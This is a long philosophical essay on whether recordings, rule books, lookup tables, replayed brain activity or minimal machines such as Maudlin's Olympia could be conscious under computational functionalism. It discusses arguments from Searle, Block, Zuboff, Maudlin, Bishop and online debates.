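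One commenter objected that a brain doesn't need anybody to write down a mapping before it can be conscious. If the right computation is enough for consciousness, and a suitable mapping from the popcorn exists in principle, it shouldn't matter that nobody has written it down. Another thought the post had found a way to rule out some interpretations, which was progress but not a refutation. Manheim agreed that "refuting" was perhaps too strong.

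A discussion of *Abandoning functionalism* quotes a related test for the claim that a waterfall is playing chess. The claim is meaningful only if we can translate between the waterfall and the game by a method too weak to play chess itself. If the method has to be able to play chess, we have no reason to attribute any of the chess to the waterfall.

This is a sensible test of whether a device is useful as a computer, but it doesn't rule out the book. Translating Anna's printed numbers into the states of her neurons is very easy, because somebody recorded those states in a simple code. Her brain had already done all the difficult computation. To rule out the book, we also need Manheim's other point, that something that only carries the results of a computation isn't performing it. That point is again about what causes what.

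### An animated picture of a brain

People have argued about cases very close to the book. In an online discussion of whether simulated brains would be conscious, Shawn Mikula asked whether an animated GIF could be conscious. The Brain Preservation Foundation (2015) describes him as a neuroscientist devoted to mapping the connections of whole mammalian brains.

Mikula imagined recording whether each of 100 billion neurons was firing during every millisecond of one second. Each millisecond becomes a black-and-white image about 333,000 pixels on each side, with one pixel for each neuron. The 1,000 images then play in an endless loop. He thought it absurd that these looping images could have a human consciousness, and took this as a sign that there is more to consciousness than reproducing neural activity in another material.

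One participant replied that the GIF has no counterfactual dependency. If you delete a pixel from one frame, the next frame doesn't change. He was willing to say that the computation that produced the frames had been conscious, whatever carried it out, but he denied that the GIF was.

Mikula asked why his opponents' theory needed counterfactual dependencies. He then offered to include them by taking the first frame as the starting state and saying that each pixel is a function of all the pixels in the previous frame. Another participant asked whether he meant only to describe the GIF differently, without changing it, since that obviously wouldn't make a difference. That objection seems right, because writing the mod 3 rule on the side of the clockwork drum wouldn't connect its lever.

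Mikula noticed a further problem with his own suggestion. The GIF doesn't determine the equations. A frame of 100 billion pixels has 2^(100 billion) possible patterns, and the GIF shows what comes after at most 1,000 of them. A huge number of functions would fit the frames equally well, and the GIF gives no reason to choose the one that Anna's brain, say, follows.

Part of the argument was about the word "simulation". Mikula pointed out that the GIF fits the ordinary definition, because it imitates a process over time. An opponent compared an emulator running an old console game with a video of someone playing it. The two might look identical on screen, but you can play only the emulated game. That difference remains whichever one we call a simulation.

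Mikula's better objection was that a conventional computer simulating a brain has a physical causal structure very unlike a brain's, so his opponents should doubt that it is conscious too. They answered that the relevant structure exists at the level of the program. When one simulated neuron affects another, real voltages in the memory representing the first lead to changes in the memory representing the second.

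That answer distinguishes a running simulation from a GIF, but it doesn't settle Mikula's doubt about computers. To exclude the rock, Chalmers required separate physical parts that affect one another in the right way. The more strictly a computationalist applies this requirement, the less clear it is that an ordinary computer meets it.

### A bee's brain in yearly editions

A second exchange supplies the dependency that the GIF lacks. In *Key questions about artificial sentience*, Long (2022) calls for a precise computational theory of sentience that would cover both animals and artificial systems. A commenter on the piece thought that people move too quickly from functionalism to conscious computers, because they haven't worked out what counts as an adequate implementation.

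The commenter imagined a publisher producing a 40-volume atlas of a bee's brain. It shows every neuron, either firing or silent, and all the connections. Each year the publisher produces a new edition showing the brain a moment later, and works out the firing patterns from those in the previous edition. After hundreds of years, the atlas has covered one second of the bee's life. The commenter's intuition was that the atlas isn't conscious.

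If the 2090 edition had wrongly shown a certain neuron firing, editors who followed the rules would have drawn the 2091 edition differently. The counterfactual condition therefore doesn't obviously exclude the atlas. The commenter wondered whether the atlas might be excluded because the printed neurons contribute too little causally to the next edition, or because the editions are too far apart in space or time. The commenter added that some of these reasons might apply equally to today's computers.

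Long agreed with the main point. He guessed that an adequate theory of implementation would solve the problem, probably with a condition like Chalmers's about reliable connections that support counterfactuals. He also said he hadn't yet worked out to his own satisfaction how to think about these questions.

The year between editions is a weak reason to deny that a computation is taking place. Most computationalists accept that a program remains the same when it runs slowly, and it is hard to see why one step a year should differ in principle from one step a second. A better question is how much the ink contributes causally to each step, which is close to the question about causal relevance that Chalmers left open.

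A computationalist can still say definitely that the finished atlas is a record in the same sense as Anna's books. The whole process of reading, working out and printing may implement a bee's brain, in which case that process is a candidate for having experiences. But once the publisher has stopped producing new editions, altering a neuron in volume 12 changes nothing in any other volume.

### What the reply costs

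If having a toothache consists in carrying out a computation, then neither a single page nor the state of Anna's brain at an instant can be a toothache. A computationalist who denies P4 can't say that an occurrent mental state is a computational state that a system could be in at a single moment, though people often talk this way.

We can still say that Anna was in pain at noon. A car can likewise be doing 50 kilometres an hour at noon, although it needs some time on either side of noon to be moving at all. A photograph of the car records where it was, but the photograph isn't moving. In the same way, Anna can have a toothache at noon even if the toothache consists of more than the arrangement of her neurons at that moment.

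The counterfactual condition doesn't secure this result by itself. A computer paused halfway through a program would still go into the right next state if it were allowed to continue. A computationalist has to add that an occurrent state, such as a pain, requires some of the transitions to actually happen. A paused machine might then keep its standing states, such as the belief that Paris is in France, because it is still set up to use them when it resumes, but it would have no pains during the pause.

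This seems fairly easy to accept, because it was already plausible that experiences are events. But the computationalist still has to explain how long an event must last to be an experience. At 1,000 readings a second, half a second of toothache spans 500 readings. The reply implies that no single reading is the ache, and that printing all 500 in the right order doesn't produce an ache. It leaves open whether the ache needed all 500 steps, or whether ten would have been enough for a very short one.

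## When someone works through the book

Anna's books do not carry out a computation because nothing turns one page into the next. A reader could supply this missing step with a rule book, which gives the state of Anna's brain at one moment and the rules for working out the next. With pencils, paper and a great deal of time, the reader could write out the successive states, and what they wrote on each sheet would depend on the sheet before. A lookup table leaves the reader less to do, because it stores an answer for every possible input and the reader only has to find the right entry.

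In both cases, the candidate for being a person is the book and the reader together, while the reader is working. A rule book on a shelf is like a paused computer.

### A page for every neuron

In Hofstadter's dialogue "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain", published in *The Mind's I* (Hofstadter and Dennett, 1981), Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a book with a page for each neuron in Einstein's brain. A patient reader could use the numbers on these pages to work out how Einstein would have replied to a question.

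In a simplified version for Anna, the page for neuron 7 might give a threshold of 3 and list the neurons that send signals to it: neuron 2 with a strength of 2, neuron 5 with a strength of 1, and neuron 9 with a strength of −1. At each step, the reader adds up the strengths of whichever of these neurons have just fired. If neurons 2 and 5 fired, the total is 3, so the reader writes a 1 for neuron 7. If neuron 9 fired as well, the total is only 2, so the reader writes a 0. After doing this for every neuron, the reader starts again with the new column of 1s and 0s. Further rules adjust the strengths, so that Anna can remember what somebody told her. A table at the front converts spoken questions into firings of the neurons connected to her ears, and one at the back converts the firings that would move her mouth into words.

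The rule book would be much shorter than the record of Anna's life. With 1,000 connections per neuron, and six characters to identify each connection and give its strength, it would fill about 500 million of the million-character books used in the earlier estimate, compared with 2 × 10^17 for the record. But at 1,000 steps per second of Anna's life, the reader would have to check 8.6 × 10^16 connections to work out a single second. Checking one connection every second without sleeping, this would take 2.7 billion years.

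This arrangement is slow, but it meets the counterfactual condition because a mistake on one sheet changes the sheets that follow. The bee atlas seemed to meet the condition for the same reason while new editions were appearing. Each neuron also has its own place on the paper, as Chalmers requires.

If a critic objects that the marks affect one another only through the reader's eyes and arithmetic, the same objection would count against an ordinary computer, which passes its stored values through a processor.

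If the rule book and its reader do produce Anna's toothache, it would belong to the whole process, and the reader wouldn't feel it. When the reader stops for lunch, Anna's experience would stop too, and she couldn't notice the gap because noticing it would take further steps in the process.

### Searle's room and the systems reply

Searle's 1980 Chinese Room argument also involves a rule book and a reader. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with English instructions for handling Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the instructions and passes out replies that a native speaker might have written. Searle concluded that carrying out a program is not enough for understanding, because the man carries out the program without understanding the Chinese.

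According to the systems reply, the man is only part of what carries out the program. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, instructions and paper, just as Anna understands English although none of her neurons does. Searle responded that the man could memorize the instructions and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender can answer that his head would now contain two sets of beliefs, one that he can express in English and another that is expressed only when he follows the rules.

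The systems reply shows that we can't infer that the system doesn't understand from the fact that the man doesn't, since a whole can have abilities that its parts lack. But it gives no reason to think that the system does understand. That would require an independent argument for the thesis of computational sufficiency, which is the thesis in question.

Still, we have a reason to distrust the feeling that nobody is in the room except the man. In a commentary on Thomas Nagel's "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", Hofstadter and Dennett observe that people find it easier to imagine being David Copperfield, who never existed, than being a particular living bat. How easily we can imagine being something is therefore a poor guide to whether it has experiences. The man is the only thing in the room we can easily imagine being, so our attention goes to him.

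### One second in a thousand years

The pen-and-paper argument is a version of this problem about experience rather than understanding. It appears on Computational Functionalism Debate, a website that collects arguments for and against digital consciousness. Vasco reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum with some remarks of his own.

The argument starts from a computer that is conscious because of the algorithm it runs. If computational functionalism is true, somebody could carry out the same algorithm by hand, doing every matrix multiplication on paper, and the result would be conscious too. The algorithm might be the one that produces your experience of being you during this second. Somebody could start working through it on paper a thousand years from now and take another thousand years to finish. An experience identical to your present one would then occur somewhere in that system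 of calculations, and it would seem to last no longer than a second to whoever had it.

At 1,000 steps per second of experience, this comes to one step a year, the same pace as the bee atlas. Keeping that pace would take about 2.7 million people, each working through one connection per second without a break for the whole millennium. Half a second of toothache would take 500 years, so the people who wrote its first steps would die long before anyone wrote the last.

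Vasco thinks the argument succeeds. He points out that digital computers perform only AND, OR and NOT operations, and he can't see how any set of these could be conscious. This is an intuition, and brains don't sound conscious when described part by part either.

A computationalist can respond to the pen-and-paper argument by accepting its conclusion that paperwork could be conscious. Quantum mechanics and general relativity are strange too, so perhaps strangeness is a bad guide to the truth. According to the website, a computationalist who reasons this way can't then reject panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present throughout nature, just for being weird. Panpsychism is often dismissed because it implies that far too many things are conscious.

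That is fair, but it doesn't make the two views equally plausible. A strange consequence counts against a theory, and how much strangeness we should accept depends on what the theory explains. The success of computational models in neuroscience helps the computationalist less here than it might seem to, because the conclusion that paperwork can be conscious follows only from the stronger claim that computing is enough for experience.

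Another way out is to add a condition that the paper fails, such as a minimum speed or a minimum intensity of physical activity. The website suggests that the thermodynamics of calculation might motivate a condition on how concentrated the process is in space and time. It adds that such conditions might be testable but may be hard to justify, and that accepting them means giving up some of the usual reasons for being a computational functionalist.

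A minimum energy requirement wouldn't exclude the paper calculation, which uses far more energy than a brain. A brain uses about 20 watts, and a person sitting at a desk uses about 100. If one person takes one second for each connection, calculating a second of Anna's life on paper uses 8.6 × 10^18 joules, compared with 20 joules in her head. Any limit that excluded the paper calculation would have to be about density or speed.

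A minimum speed would also mean that experience could vanish without any change in the computation. If a computer simulation of Anna were slowed to just below the limit, she would supposedly stop feeling her toothache, but the program would go through the same steps and she would still complain about the pain in the same words. Someone who thinks that physical timing matters to experience in its own right can accept this, but someone drawn to the computational theory because it makes physical details irrelevant probably can't.

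### Toby and Vasco

A reader called Toby defended the possibility of conscious paper in the comments on the repost. He argued that if the brain obeys the known laws of physics, then unlimited time, ink and paper would be enough to simulate it, and the simulation would talk and think like you and share all your opinions. He asked whether, if the simulation were all that ever existed of you, you would never have existed as a conscious being, even though your thoughts and utterances were part of the world. He found that harder to believe than conscious paper.

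Part of this begs the question, because the paper would certainly contain your utterances, but whether it contained your *thoughts* depends on whether carrying out the computation is enough for thinking. Without the word "thoughts", Toby's case is that a system could produce everything you would ever say and still have no experiences. Many people find that surprising, but it isn't absurd.

Vasco first replied that the simulation would be impossible. If space is continuous, fully reproducing a brain's behaviour would take infinite resources. If space instead comes in units of the Planck volume, a brain contains about 2.84 × 10^101 of them, so at one bit per unit the simulation would need far more bits than there are atoms in the universe (about 10^80). Toby answered that doing a modern computer's work by hand is also impossible in practice, so both sides were already assuming unlimited paper.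 He also thought a fine enough approximation would do, and mentioned the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on how much information a given volume can contain.

Toby makes the stronger argument in this exchange. Vasco's figure rests on the assumption that a simulation has to track every Planck volume, but nobody has shown that a toothache depends on anything so small.

They also disagreed about the thousand-year moment. Toby didn't see why it was supposed to be weird, since slowing down everything in your brain would obviously make your experiences take longer. He said a spaceship travelling close to the speed of light would do this. Vasco objected that the traveller's brain doesn't slow down in its own frame of reference. The traveller ages normally and returns to find more time has passed on Earth. Toby replied that Earth's frame is equally valid, and that in that frame, every process in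 the traveller's brain really is slower.

Both descriptions of the spaceship are correct, but Vasco is right that it is a poor match for the paper. Each step takes a year by the watches of the people doing the calculation. Toby needs an example of a brain that is slow in its own surroundings. Vasco suggested that the nearest real case might be a cryopreserved brain, one stored at very low temperature, and said he doesn't think such brains are conscious. But the relevant activity in a frozen brain has practically stopped, so hardly anyone on either side would expect it to have experiences, and we can learn little from it about a brain that keeps going at one step a year.

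Vasco eventually granted that an infinitely powerful computer could reproduce a person's behaviour as accurately as you like, but denied that this was sufficient or necessary for consciousness. An infinitely large lookup table could do the same, and he thinks it would have practically no consciousness. He thinks consciousness depends on the algorithm and how it is physically implemented, and that handwritten logical operations can copy a digital computer's algorithm but only the inputs and outputs of a brain. So if the paper isn't conscious, he thinks we should doubt that a computer could be, but not that humans are.

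The weak point is the claim that paper can copy only a brain's inputs and outputs. Anna's rule book also gives the state of each of her neurons at every step in between. If what matters in her brain is an algorithm that her neurons carry out, the reader carries it out too. Vasco has to say either that her neurons run no such algorithm or that it matters what runs it. Either way he rejects the computational theory, and the pen-and-paper argument gives no reason to do so on those grounds. His contrast between the paper and the lookup table is good, though.

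### A book of ready-made answers

A lookup table for Anna would list what she would say next at every point in every possible conversation, and it would contain nothing about her neurons. The computer scientist John McCarthy mentioned the idea in passing in 1956, according to *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013). The philosopher Ned Block gave the first thorough analysis in 1981. Block was writing about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with someone or something and tries to tell whether it is a person.

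In Block's version, programmers list every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a conversation that starts that way and sends the next line. In McDermott's example, the judge remarks on the sunny weather, and the machine answers that the forecast was for rain. The judge then admits lying. The machine looks up the conversation so far and finds the reply "I guess I pass the first part of the test!"

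The table would have to be absurdly large. If each message has 100 characters and there are 30 symbols to choose from, the judge's first message alone could be any of

30^100 ≈ 5 × 10^147

strings. Each needs a reply, even if it is only a puzzled response to gibberish. There are about 3 × 10^295 possible pairs of first and second messages, and the numbers go on multiplying for an hour. The table also has to store the timing of every character. A person asked to divide 40,803 by 203 usually takes longer than one asked to add 347 and 702, and a judge would soon get suspicious if both answers arrived at the same speed.

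| | Record | Rule book | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it holds | The states Anna's brain passed through | One state of her brain and the rules for the next | Her next reply at every point in every possible conversation |
| Size | 2 × 10^17 books | 5 × 10^8 books | More than 10^147 entries |
| The reader's job | None | Work out what every neuron does next | Find the entry |
| Effect of one misprint | No other page changes | Later states of the simulated brain can change | One reply changes in one possible conversation |

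Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He argued that intelligence depends on the information processing that produces sensible replies, and not just on the capacity to give them.

The table is harder to exclude than the calculator that always shows 12, because the table would have given a sensible reply whatever the judge had typed. It would meet a counterfactual condition that covered only inputs and outputs. A computationalist who wants to exclude it has to require something about the steps between input and output.

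### Could the table be an optimized mind?

McDermott thinks that people dismiss the table too quickly. They compare a person with the little program that searches the table, and that program is obviously stupid. He argues that they should compare the person with the whole table. Complaining that the search program is stupid is like complaining that the man in the Chinese Room doesn't know Chinese.

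He sets three ground rules. The table must be complete and must not rely on vague tricks to fool the judge. Its makers must not produce it by having sentient beings act out every possible response, since the intelligence would then plainly belong to those beings. And it must remain possible that cognitive science will one day produce a computational model of the human mind, at least of the aspects that don't involve what experience is like.

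Now suppose such a model exists. Programmers routinely use automatic methods to turn one program into a faster one that gives the same results. McDermott argues that the table could be an optimized version of the model, produced in this way. If we would credit the model with certain mental states, we should credit the table with them too. The table would have the same intelligence with "just a shorter lifespan", because it runs out after an hour. He concludes that nobody has shown that the table would be intelligent, but that we can't dismiss the possibility out of hand.

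The three-state machine shows what such an optimization could involve. Its rule has six cases, and each new state takes a small calculation. Instead, we could work out in advance where the machine would end up after each of the 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 possible sequences of one to four inputs. For example, the entry for 1, 1, 0, 1 is 0, and the entry for 1, 1 is 2. Someone with this list could give the same answers as the wheel for the first four inputs without adding anything or finding a remainder.

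The example also shows that an optimization can preserve every answer without preserving all the steps that produced it. All the adding took place while somebody was making the list. If Anna's toothache consists in certain steps taking place, and a programmer has replaced those steps with a stored "ouch", then looking up the "ouch" doesn't carry them out. McDermott's argument also needs the claim that mental states survive any change that keeps the answers the same, which someone who agrees with Block will reject.

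There may be a problem with the second ground rule too. The obvious way to fill in the table is to run the model on every possible conversation. But if the model has a mind, a sentient being has then acted out every possible response, and the rule excludes the table. To avoid this, the automatic method would have to find the replies without carrying out the steps that give the model its mind, and it isn't clear that any method could.

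McDermott's case is strongest for standing states such as beliefs, since the table, like the sleeping Anna, would give the right answer if somebody asked where Paris was. But for a functionalist, a belief also has to work together with other states. Suppose Anna comes to believe that her sister has moved to Paris. That one change affects what she says about train tickets, birthday cards and the weather. Somebody would have to rewrite an enormous number of separate entries to give the table the same belief, because no single part of the table affects all those answers. So nothing in the table plays the role of Anna's belief, even though the table reproduces everything she would say because of it.

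### The same structure from outside

A recent mathematical result may seem to give the table a stronger claim to a mind. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, discuss a way of identifying a system's states by everything the system would go on to do. Let *x* be a state and *w* any sequence of future inputs. Then *b*(*x*, *w*) is the output the system would give if it started in *x* and received *w*. Two states *x* and *y* count as the same if

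*b*(*x*, *w*) = *b*(*y*, *w*) for every possible *w*.

Merging all the states that count as the same gives the system's canonical functional structure. Any two systems with the same complete input-output behaviour have the same canonical structure.

Suppose the wheel's lamp lights only in state 0, and an endless version of the list records whether the lamp should be on after every possible sequence of inputs. The list has different entries for the sequences "1" and "1, 1, 1, 1". Both sequences leave the wheel in state 1, so the lamp will behave the same way after either one, whatever inputs come next. The two entries therefore count as one state. Merging all such entries reduces the endless list to three states, with the same transitions as the wheel.

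The result holds only for a complete table. Kanai and Ma mean a table expanded to cover every possible input history. No printed table could do that for a machine that can run forever. Block's table stops after an hour, so it could share its canonical structure only with a model of Anna that also stops after an hour. This is a small concession, because a person can have a toothache within an hour.

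A shared canonical structure would make the table and its reader together a mind if having a mind depended only on this structure. But the structure describes behaviour, both actual and possible. Putnam once imagined people who suppress every sign of pain. Suppose one version of Anna has a toothache that she would never reveal under any circumstances, and another has no toothache but is otherwise the same. If they would behave the same way in every possible situation, they have the same canonical structure, though only one of them is suffering. A theory of consciousness that doesn't distinguish between them is incomplete.

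Kanai and Ma themselves say that the canonical structure is not enough for consciousness. They propose a richer structure that also includes how changing one internal part of a system would affect the others. The rule book and the lookup table differ in this richer structure. A reader of the rule book can change the mark for neuron 7 and see what happens to neuron 12 a few steps later. The lookup table has no mark for neuron 7. A reader can lose their place and give the reply from a different conversation, but no change to the table corresponds to one neuron firing when it shouldn't.

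They also require that the states be real distinctions that affect how the system behaves, rather than labels applied by an observer. A closed rule book fails this test because the difference between a printed 1 and a printed 0 affects nothing else in the book. Once the reader is at work, that difference affects what appears on the next sheet. The rule book and its reader are therefore a serious candidate for consciousness on this account, but only if consciousness depends on this sort of internal organization. Someone who denies that the reader and the paper could have Anna's toothache can reject that condition, or can accept it and name some part of her brain's organization that the calculation on paper leaves out.

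## Brains and machines that only replay a recording

Suppose engineers load the record of Anna's life into a machine wired to every neuron of a living brain, and the machine makes each neuron fire exactly when hers did. Unlike a closed book, this brain is active, and its states follow one another in time. But no state produces the next, because the machine takes each one from the record. If the brain still has Anna's toothache, half of P4 is true, since it makes no difference whether anything produces each set of numbers from the one before. The only remaining difference between the books and the brain would be that nothing happens in the books.

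### A brain in more and more pieces

Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) reaches a brain of this kind by small steps. A disease is destroying a young man's body, so his scientist friends move his brain to a nutrient bath and use electrodes to produce the patterns of firing that pleasant situations would have caused. They believe that what a person experiences depends on the activity of the nervous system. They therefore think he will have the experience of looking through a hole in a frozen pond if his brain fires just as it would have if he were really doing so. A body and a pond are usually present when someone has this experience, but the friends think neither is necessary.

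Then a drunken watchman falls against the bath, and his arm splits the brain into its two hemispheres. The friends plan to replace each broken connection with a tiny wire across the gap. The plan drops the condition of *proximity*. A worried colleague called Cassander asks whether a whole-brain experience might require the halves to be together. The others reply that nothing in the parts responsible for speech or thought would register the change, and that if somebody attached a mouth to the brain, it would report the same enjoyment as before.

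But signals take time to travel by wire or radio, and late signals would garble the pattern. One of the friends therefore suggests fitting each hemisphere with an "impulse cartridge", which plays a program of the impulses that the other hemisphere would have sent. This drops *causal connection*, since neither hemisphere now affects the other. The friends defend it as before, on the grounds that a neuron receives the same impulse whether it comes from another neuron or from a cartridge.

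Because each half has its own supply of impulses, it can also run at any time. One laboratory can run the left hemisphere one day and another can run the right the next. The timing of one half's activity has no effect on the other, so the friends drop the requirement of *synchronization*. They also drop *topology*, the position of the hemispheres relative to each other.

A thousand years later, people have divided the brain so finely that each of its billions of neurons has its own bath, cartridge and keeper. The keepers have restored, without much thought, the condition that the neurons fire in the right order and at the right times, perhaps because programming them would otherwise become absurd.

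A keeper called Spoilar replaces a worn-out neuron with a fresh one of the same type. This gives up *neural identity*, but few people object, because metabolism replaces the matter of a neuron anyway. Someone then accidentally breaks another keeper's bath. That keeper asks to use Spoilar's neuron instead, and Spoilar realizes that one neuron could do the work of every neuron of its type. A neuron doesn't register whether it has fired before or in what order the others fire, so one neuron of each type firing *once* should be enough for every possible experience. If so, the baths were never needed, because neurons of every type are already firing in the keepers' own heads.

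Spoilar then notices that if so little physical activity is enough for so many experiences, his own experiences give him no reason to believe that he has a brain, or that the physiology behind the project is true. The theory undermines itself unless Cassander was right about at least one of the conditions.

### Which condition should have stayed

The friends always argue from what a single part of the brain could register. But a single part never registers its relations to the others, so this argument would eliminate every relation, including any that mattered. In their comments on the story, Hofstadter and Dennett ask whether publishers could likewise print the alphabet once and no longer need books. Changing the order of the letters in a novel changes the novel, even though no letter registers its neighbours.

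The argument about the mouth also fails partway through the story. A mouth attached to the left hemisphere could describe the pond even if the right hemisphere ran a day later. Once every neuron has its own bath, no working group of neurons is left to move a mouth, so somebody would have to give the mouth a cartridge too.

Hofstadter and Dennett also ask where the programs come from. They imagine a television strike in which a company sends viewers cartridges that produce ten channels of realistic programmes. Inventing these programmes from nothing would be practically impossible, so the cartridges would have to draw on recordings of real events. Similarly, the practical way to find out what Anna's right hemisphere would have sent to her left one is to run a right hemisphere. That explains how the information got into the cartridge, but a replay might still have an experience of its own.

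A computationalist would say that the friends' mistake was to use the cartridges. As Maudlin (1989) points out in *Computation and Consciousness*, the wires preserve facts such as "if neuron A had not fired, neuron B would not have fired". With a cartridge, B fires whatever A does. The scattered neurons therefore no longer carry out the program, so the later steps of the story don't follow.

On this reply, part of the experience could remain after the friends install the cartridges. Each hemisphere keeps all its internal connections and loses only those that crossed the gap. If everything Anna's toothache requires happens in the left hemisphere, the toothache could survive there.

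### Playing the recording back into the same neurons

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, imagine a replay in an undivided brain. The action potentials, or electrical spikes, of every neuron in a person's brain are recorded during a conscious experience and then played back into the same neurons. The neurons, their positions and the timing of their spikes stay the same, and only what makes them fire changes. They argue that the possible outcomes challenge the usual view of a causal link between action potentials and consciousness.

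A later paper, *Does neural computation feel like something?*, describes a version in which a woman presses a button when she consciously sees a green light. The recording captures the activity of every neuron from when the light goes on until she presses the button. Nobody can yet do this with a whole human brain, so the paper simulates a much simpler artificial one, in which a light sensor feeds two input nodes that pass signals to a visual cortex. A simulation can show exactly what a replay preserves, but not whether the replay feels like anything.

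Trying the replay on a person might not settle the question either. Her finger would press the button because the recorded activity includes the command to press it. If the replay also changed her synapses as the original experience did, she would later remember seeing the light, whether or not she saw anything during the replay.

### The laziest conscious machine

Maudlin asks how little a machine could do and still count as conscious if the computational theory is true. He doesn't rely on scattered neurons or water pipes seeming too strange to be conscious, since he finds it just as puzzling that neurons can produce a toothache.

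He starts with a machine called Klara. According to the theory, the program she runs is enough for some experience, such as a toothache. She could be clockwork, though she might then have to be as big as the solar system. Her memory is a row of water troughs, each storing a 1 when full and a 0 when empty. At each step she checks a trough, fills or empties it if the program requires this, and goes to another.

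Maudlin knows which troughs Klara will visit on one run, so he can arrange them in that order. If she returns to a trough, he puts a second one at the later place and joins the two with a pipe so that they fill and empty together. Klara's visits now run from left to right, so a much simpler machine, Olympia, can do the same job with an arm that slides along the row. A hose on the arm fills the troughs Klara would have filled, and the arm knocks out the plugs of those she would have emptied.

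So far Olympia resembles the clockwork drum, whose lever connects to nothing. The arm makes the same movements whatever the troughs contain, so Olympia fails the counterfactual condition. Maudlin agrees that it isn't carrying out any interesting computation.

He then adds machinery to meet the condition. Each trough gets a float, set at the level the water will have when the arm arrives. A chain connects the float to a complete copy of Klara, which a block of wood holds in the state she would have reached by that step. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays still and the arm goes on to the next trough. At any other level, the float moves and pulls out the block. That copy of Klara then takes over, while another chain stops the arm.

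The three-state machine is a small example of this. Its inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 become four troughs that are full, full, empty and full. The arm's positions over them count as states 0, 1, 2 and 2, and its final position counts as 0. A spare copy of Turing's wheel sits next to each trough and starts turning only if the water in that trough is at the wrong level.

| Trough | Expected contents | Where the spare wheel is waiting | States if only this trough had been different |
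|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| 2 | Full | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| 3 | Empty | 2 | 0, 1, 2, 0, 1 |
| 4 | Full | 2 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 2 |

Every list in the last column follows the mod 3 rule, and the same arrangement would handle any other four inputs. The machine meets the counterfactual condition, but when it receives the expected inputs, the arm slides past four wheels that don't move.

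An Olympia with a toothache would be much larger. If Klara took one step for each connection that the reader of Anna's rule book has to check, half a second of toothache would take about 4 × 10^16 steps. Olympia would need a copy of Klara for every step, and none of these copies would move on the expected run.

### The conflict

The problem with Olympia depends on a relation that philosophers call supervenience. Experience supervenes on physical activity if there can be no difference in experience without a difference in activity. Maudlin argues that a computational theory of consciousness can't accept all of the following claims:

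- Sufficiency: there is a program such that anything running it on the right data has a toothache while it runs.
- Necessity: nothing has a toothache unless it is carrying out some nontrivial computation.
- Supervenience: if two systems have exactly the same physical activity during a period, they have the same experiences during that period.

Sufficiency implies that Olympia has a toothache when she runs the program. Necessity implies that the arm alone, without the extra machinery, doesn't have one, because it isn't carrying out a nontrivial computation. But the extra machinery does nothing on this run, so the activity is the same with or without it. Supervenience therefore implies that either both Olympia and the arm have a toothache or neither does.

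Maudlin makes the difference between the two cases even smaller. Suppose somebody hangs a thin piece of metal between the stopped gears of each copy of Klara, without touching them. If a chain pulled out the wooden block, the gears would jam against the metal. Olympia no longer meets the counterfactual condition, so the computationalist has to say that her toothache has gone. Or suppose the chains slowly rust. Once they are too weak to pull out the blocks, the toothache should stop on this view, although the arm moves exactly as before.

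A computationalist might answer that the activity isn't the same, because different things would have happened with other inputs. Maudlin compares this to a pinball table after somebody removes a few pins that the ball never comes near. If the ball starts in the same way, it follows the same path for the same reasons. Removing the pins changes what would have happened if the ball had gone elsewhere, but it doesn't change what the ball is doing now.

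He applies the point to brains too. Suppose two perfect recordings of a person's neurons match exactly, but after the first, somebody cut a synapse that played no part in the activity on either occasion. Researchers would conclude that the person had the same experience twice, but the counterfactual condition gives the computationalist a reason to doubt it. The computationalist could say that one idle synapse is such a tiny part of a brain's organization that losing it makes no noticeable difference, but would still have to explain why losing enough idle synapses would end the experience.

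### Is Olympia really running the program?

A computationalist can use Chalmers's requirement of matching parts to deny that Olympia carries out the right computation. On the expected run, only the arm's position corresponds to Klara's internal state. If that state is a long list of numbers, as a brain's would be, Olympia has no separate part for each number. Klein's chapter *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* (2018) notes that Maudlin reads computationalism narrowly, as the claim that some Turing machine can be conscious.

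This may only delay the problem, because someone could build an Olympia neuron by neuron. Each neuron in Anna's brain would get a player that fires on schedule, along with a healthy spare neuron that takes over if the incoming signals differ from the expected ones. The brain would then have a separate part for each neuron and would respond correctly to any change. The spare neurons would stay silent on the expected run.

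Hardcastle's *Conscious Computations* raises a different objection, that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. She argues that a computational theory of consciousness is still possible. The two machines do work differently. Klara may check a map and calculate where to go next, while Olympia's arm just slides to the right. If a toothache depends on Klara's detailed steps, Olympia needn't have one. But the theory then has to specify which details matter, and it can't exclude Olympia just because she is a problem for the theory.

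### Bishop's two robots

Bishop reaches a similar conclusion by removing unused structure a little at a time. He imagines a robot, R1, whose program reproduces the detailed organization of a system that has experiences. A second robot, R2, goes through the same states in a fixed sequence. Both face a red square and keep reporting its colour.

Wherever R1's program could branch, Bishop deletes a path it doesn't take. On the run 1, 1, 0, 1, the three-state machine has a fork at each of its four steps. If we replace the first fork with a rule that always leads to state 1, the wheel still gives the same record. Once we replace all four, it is no different from the clockwork drum. In the same way, R1 gradually becomes R2, while the states it actually goes through never change.

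If R1 has a vivid experience of red and R2 has none, then somewhere in the series, deleting a path that the robot was never going to take must make the experience fade or stop. Bishop finds this implausible and concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience. Since any open system can go through R2's states under one of Putnam's mappings, every such system would have that experience too. He regards this as a reason to reject functionalism.

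He modelled the argument on one Chalmers published in 1995 in *defence* of functionalism. Chalmers imagined replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do the same job. If the final silicon system had no experience, either a single replacement would make a rich experience vanish suddenly, or experience would fade gradually. In the second case, someone halfway through might see only pale pink but sincerely insist that they saw bright red. Chalmers thought it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience, so he concluded that the silicon brain would probably have the same experience as the original.

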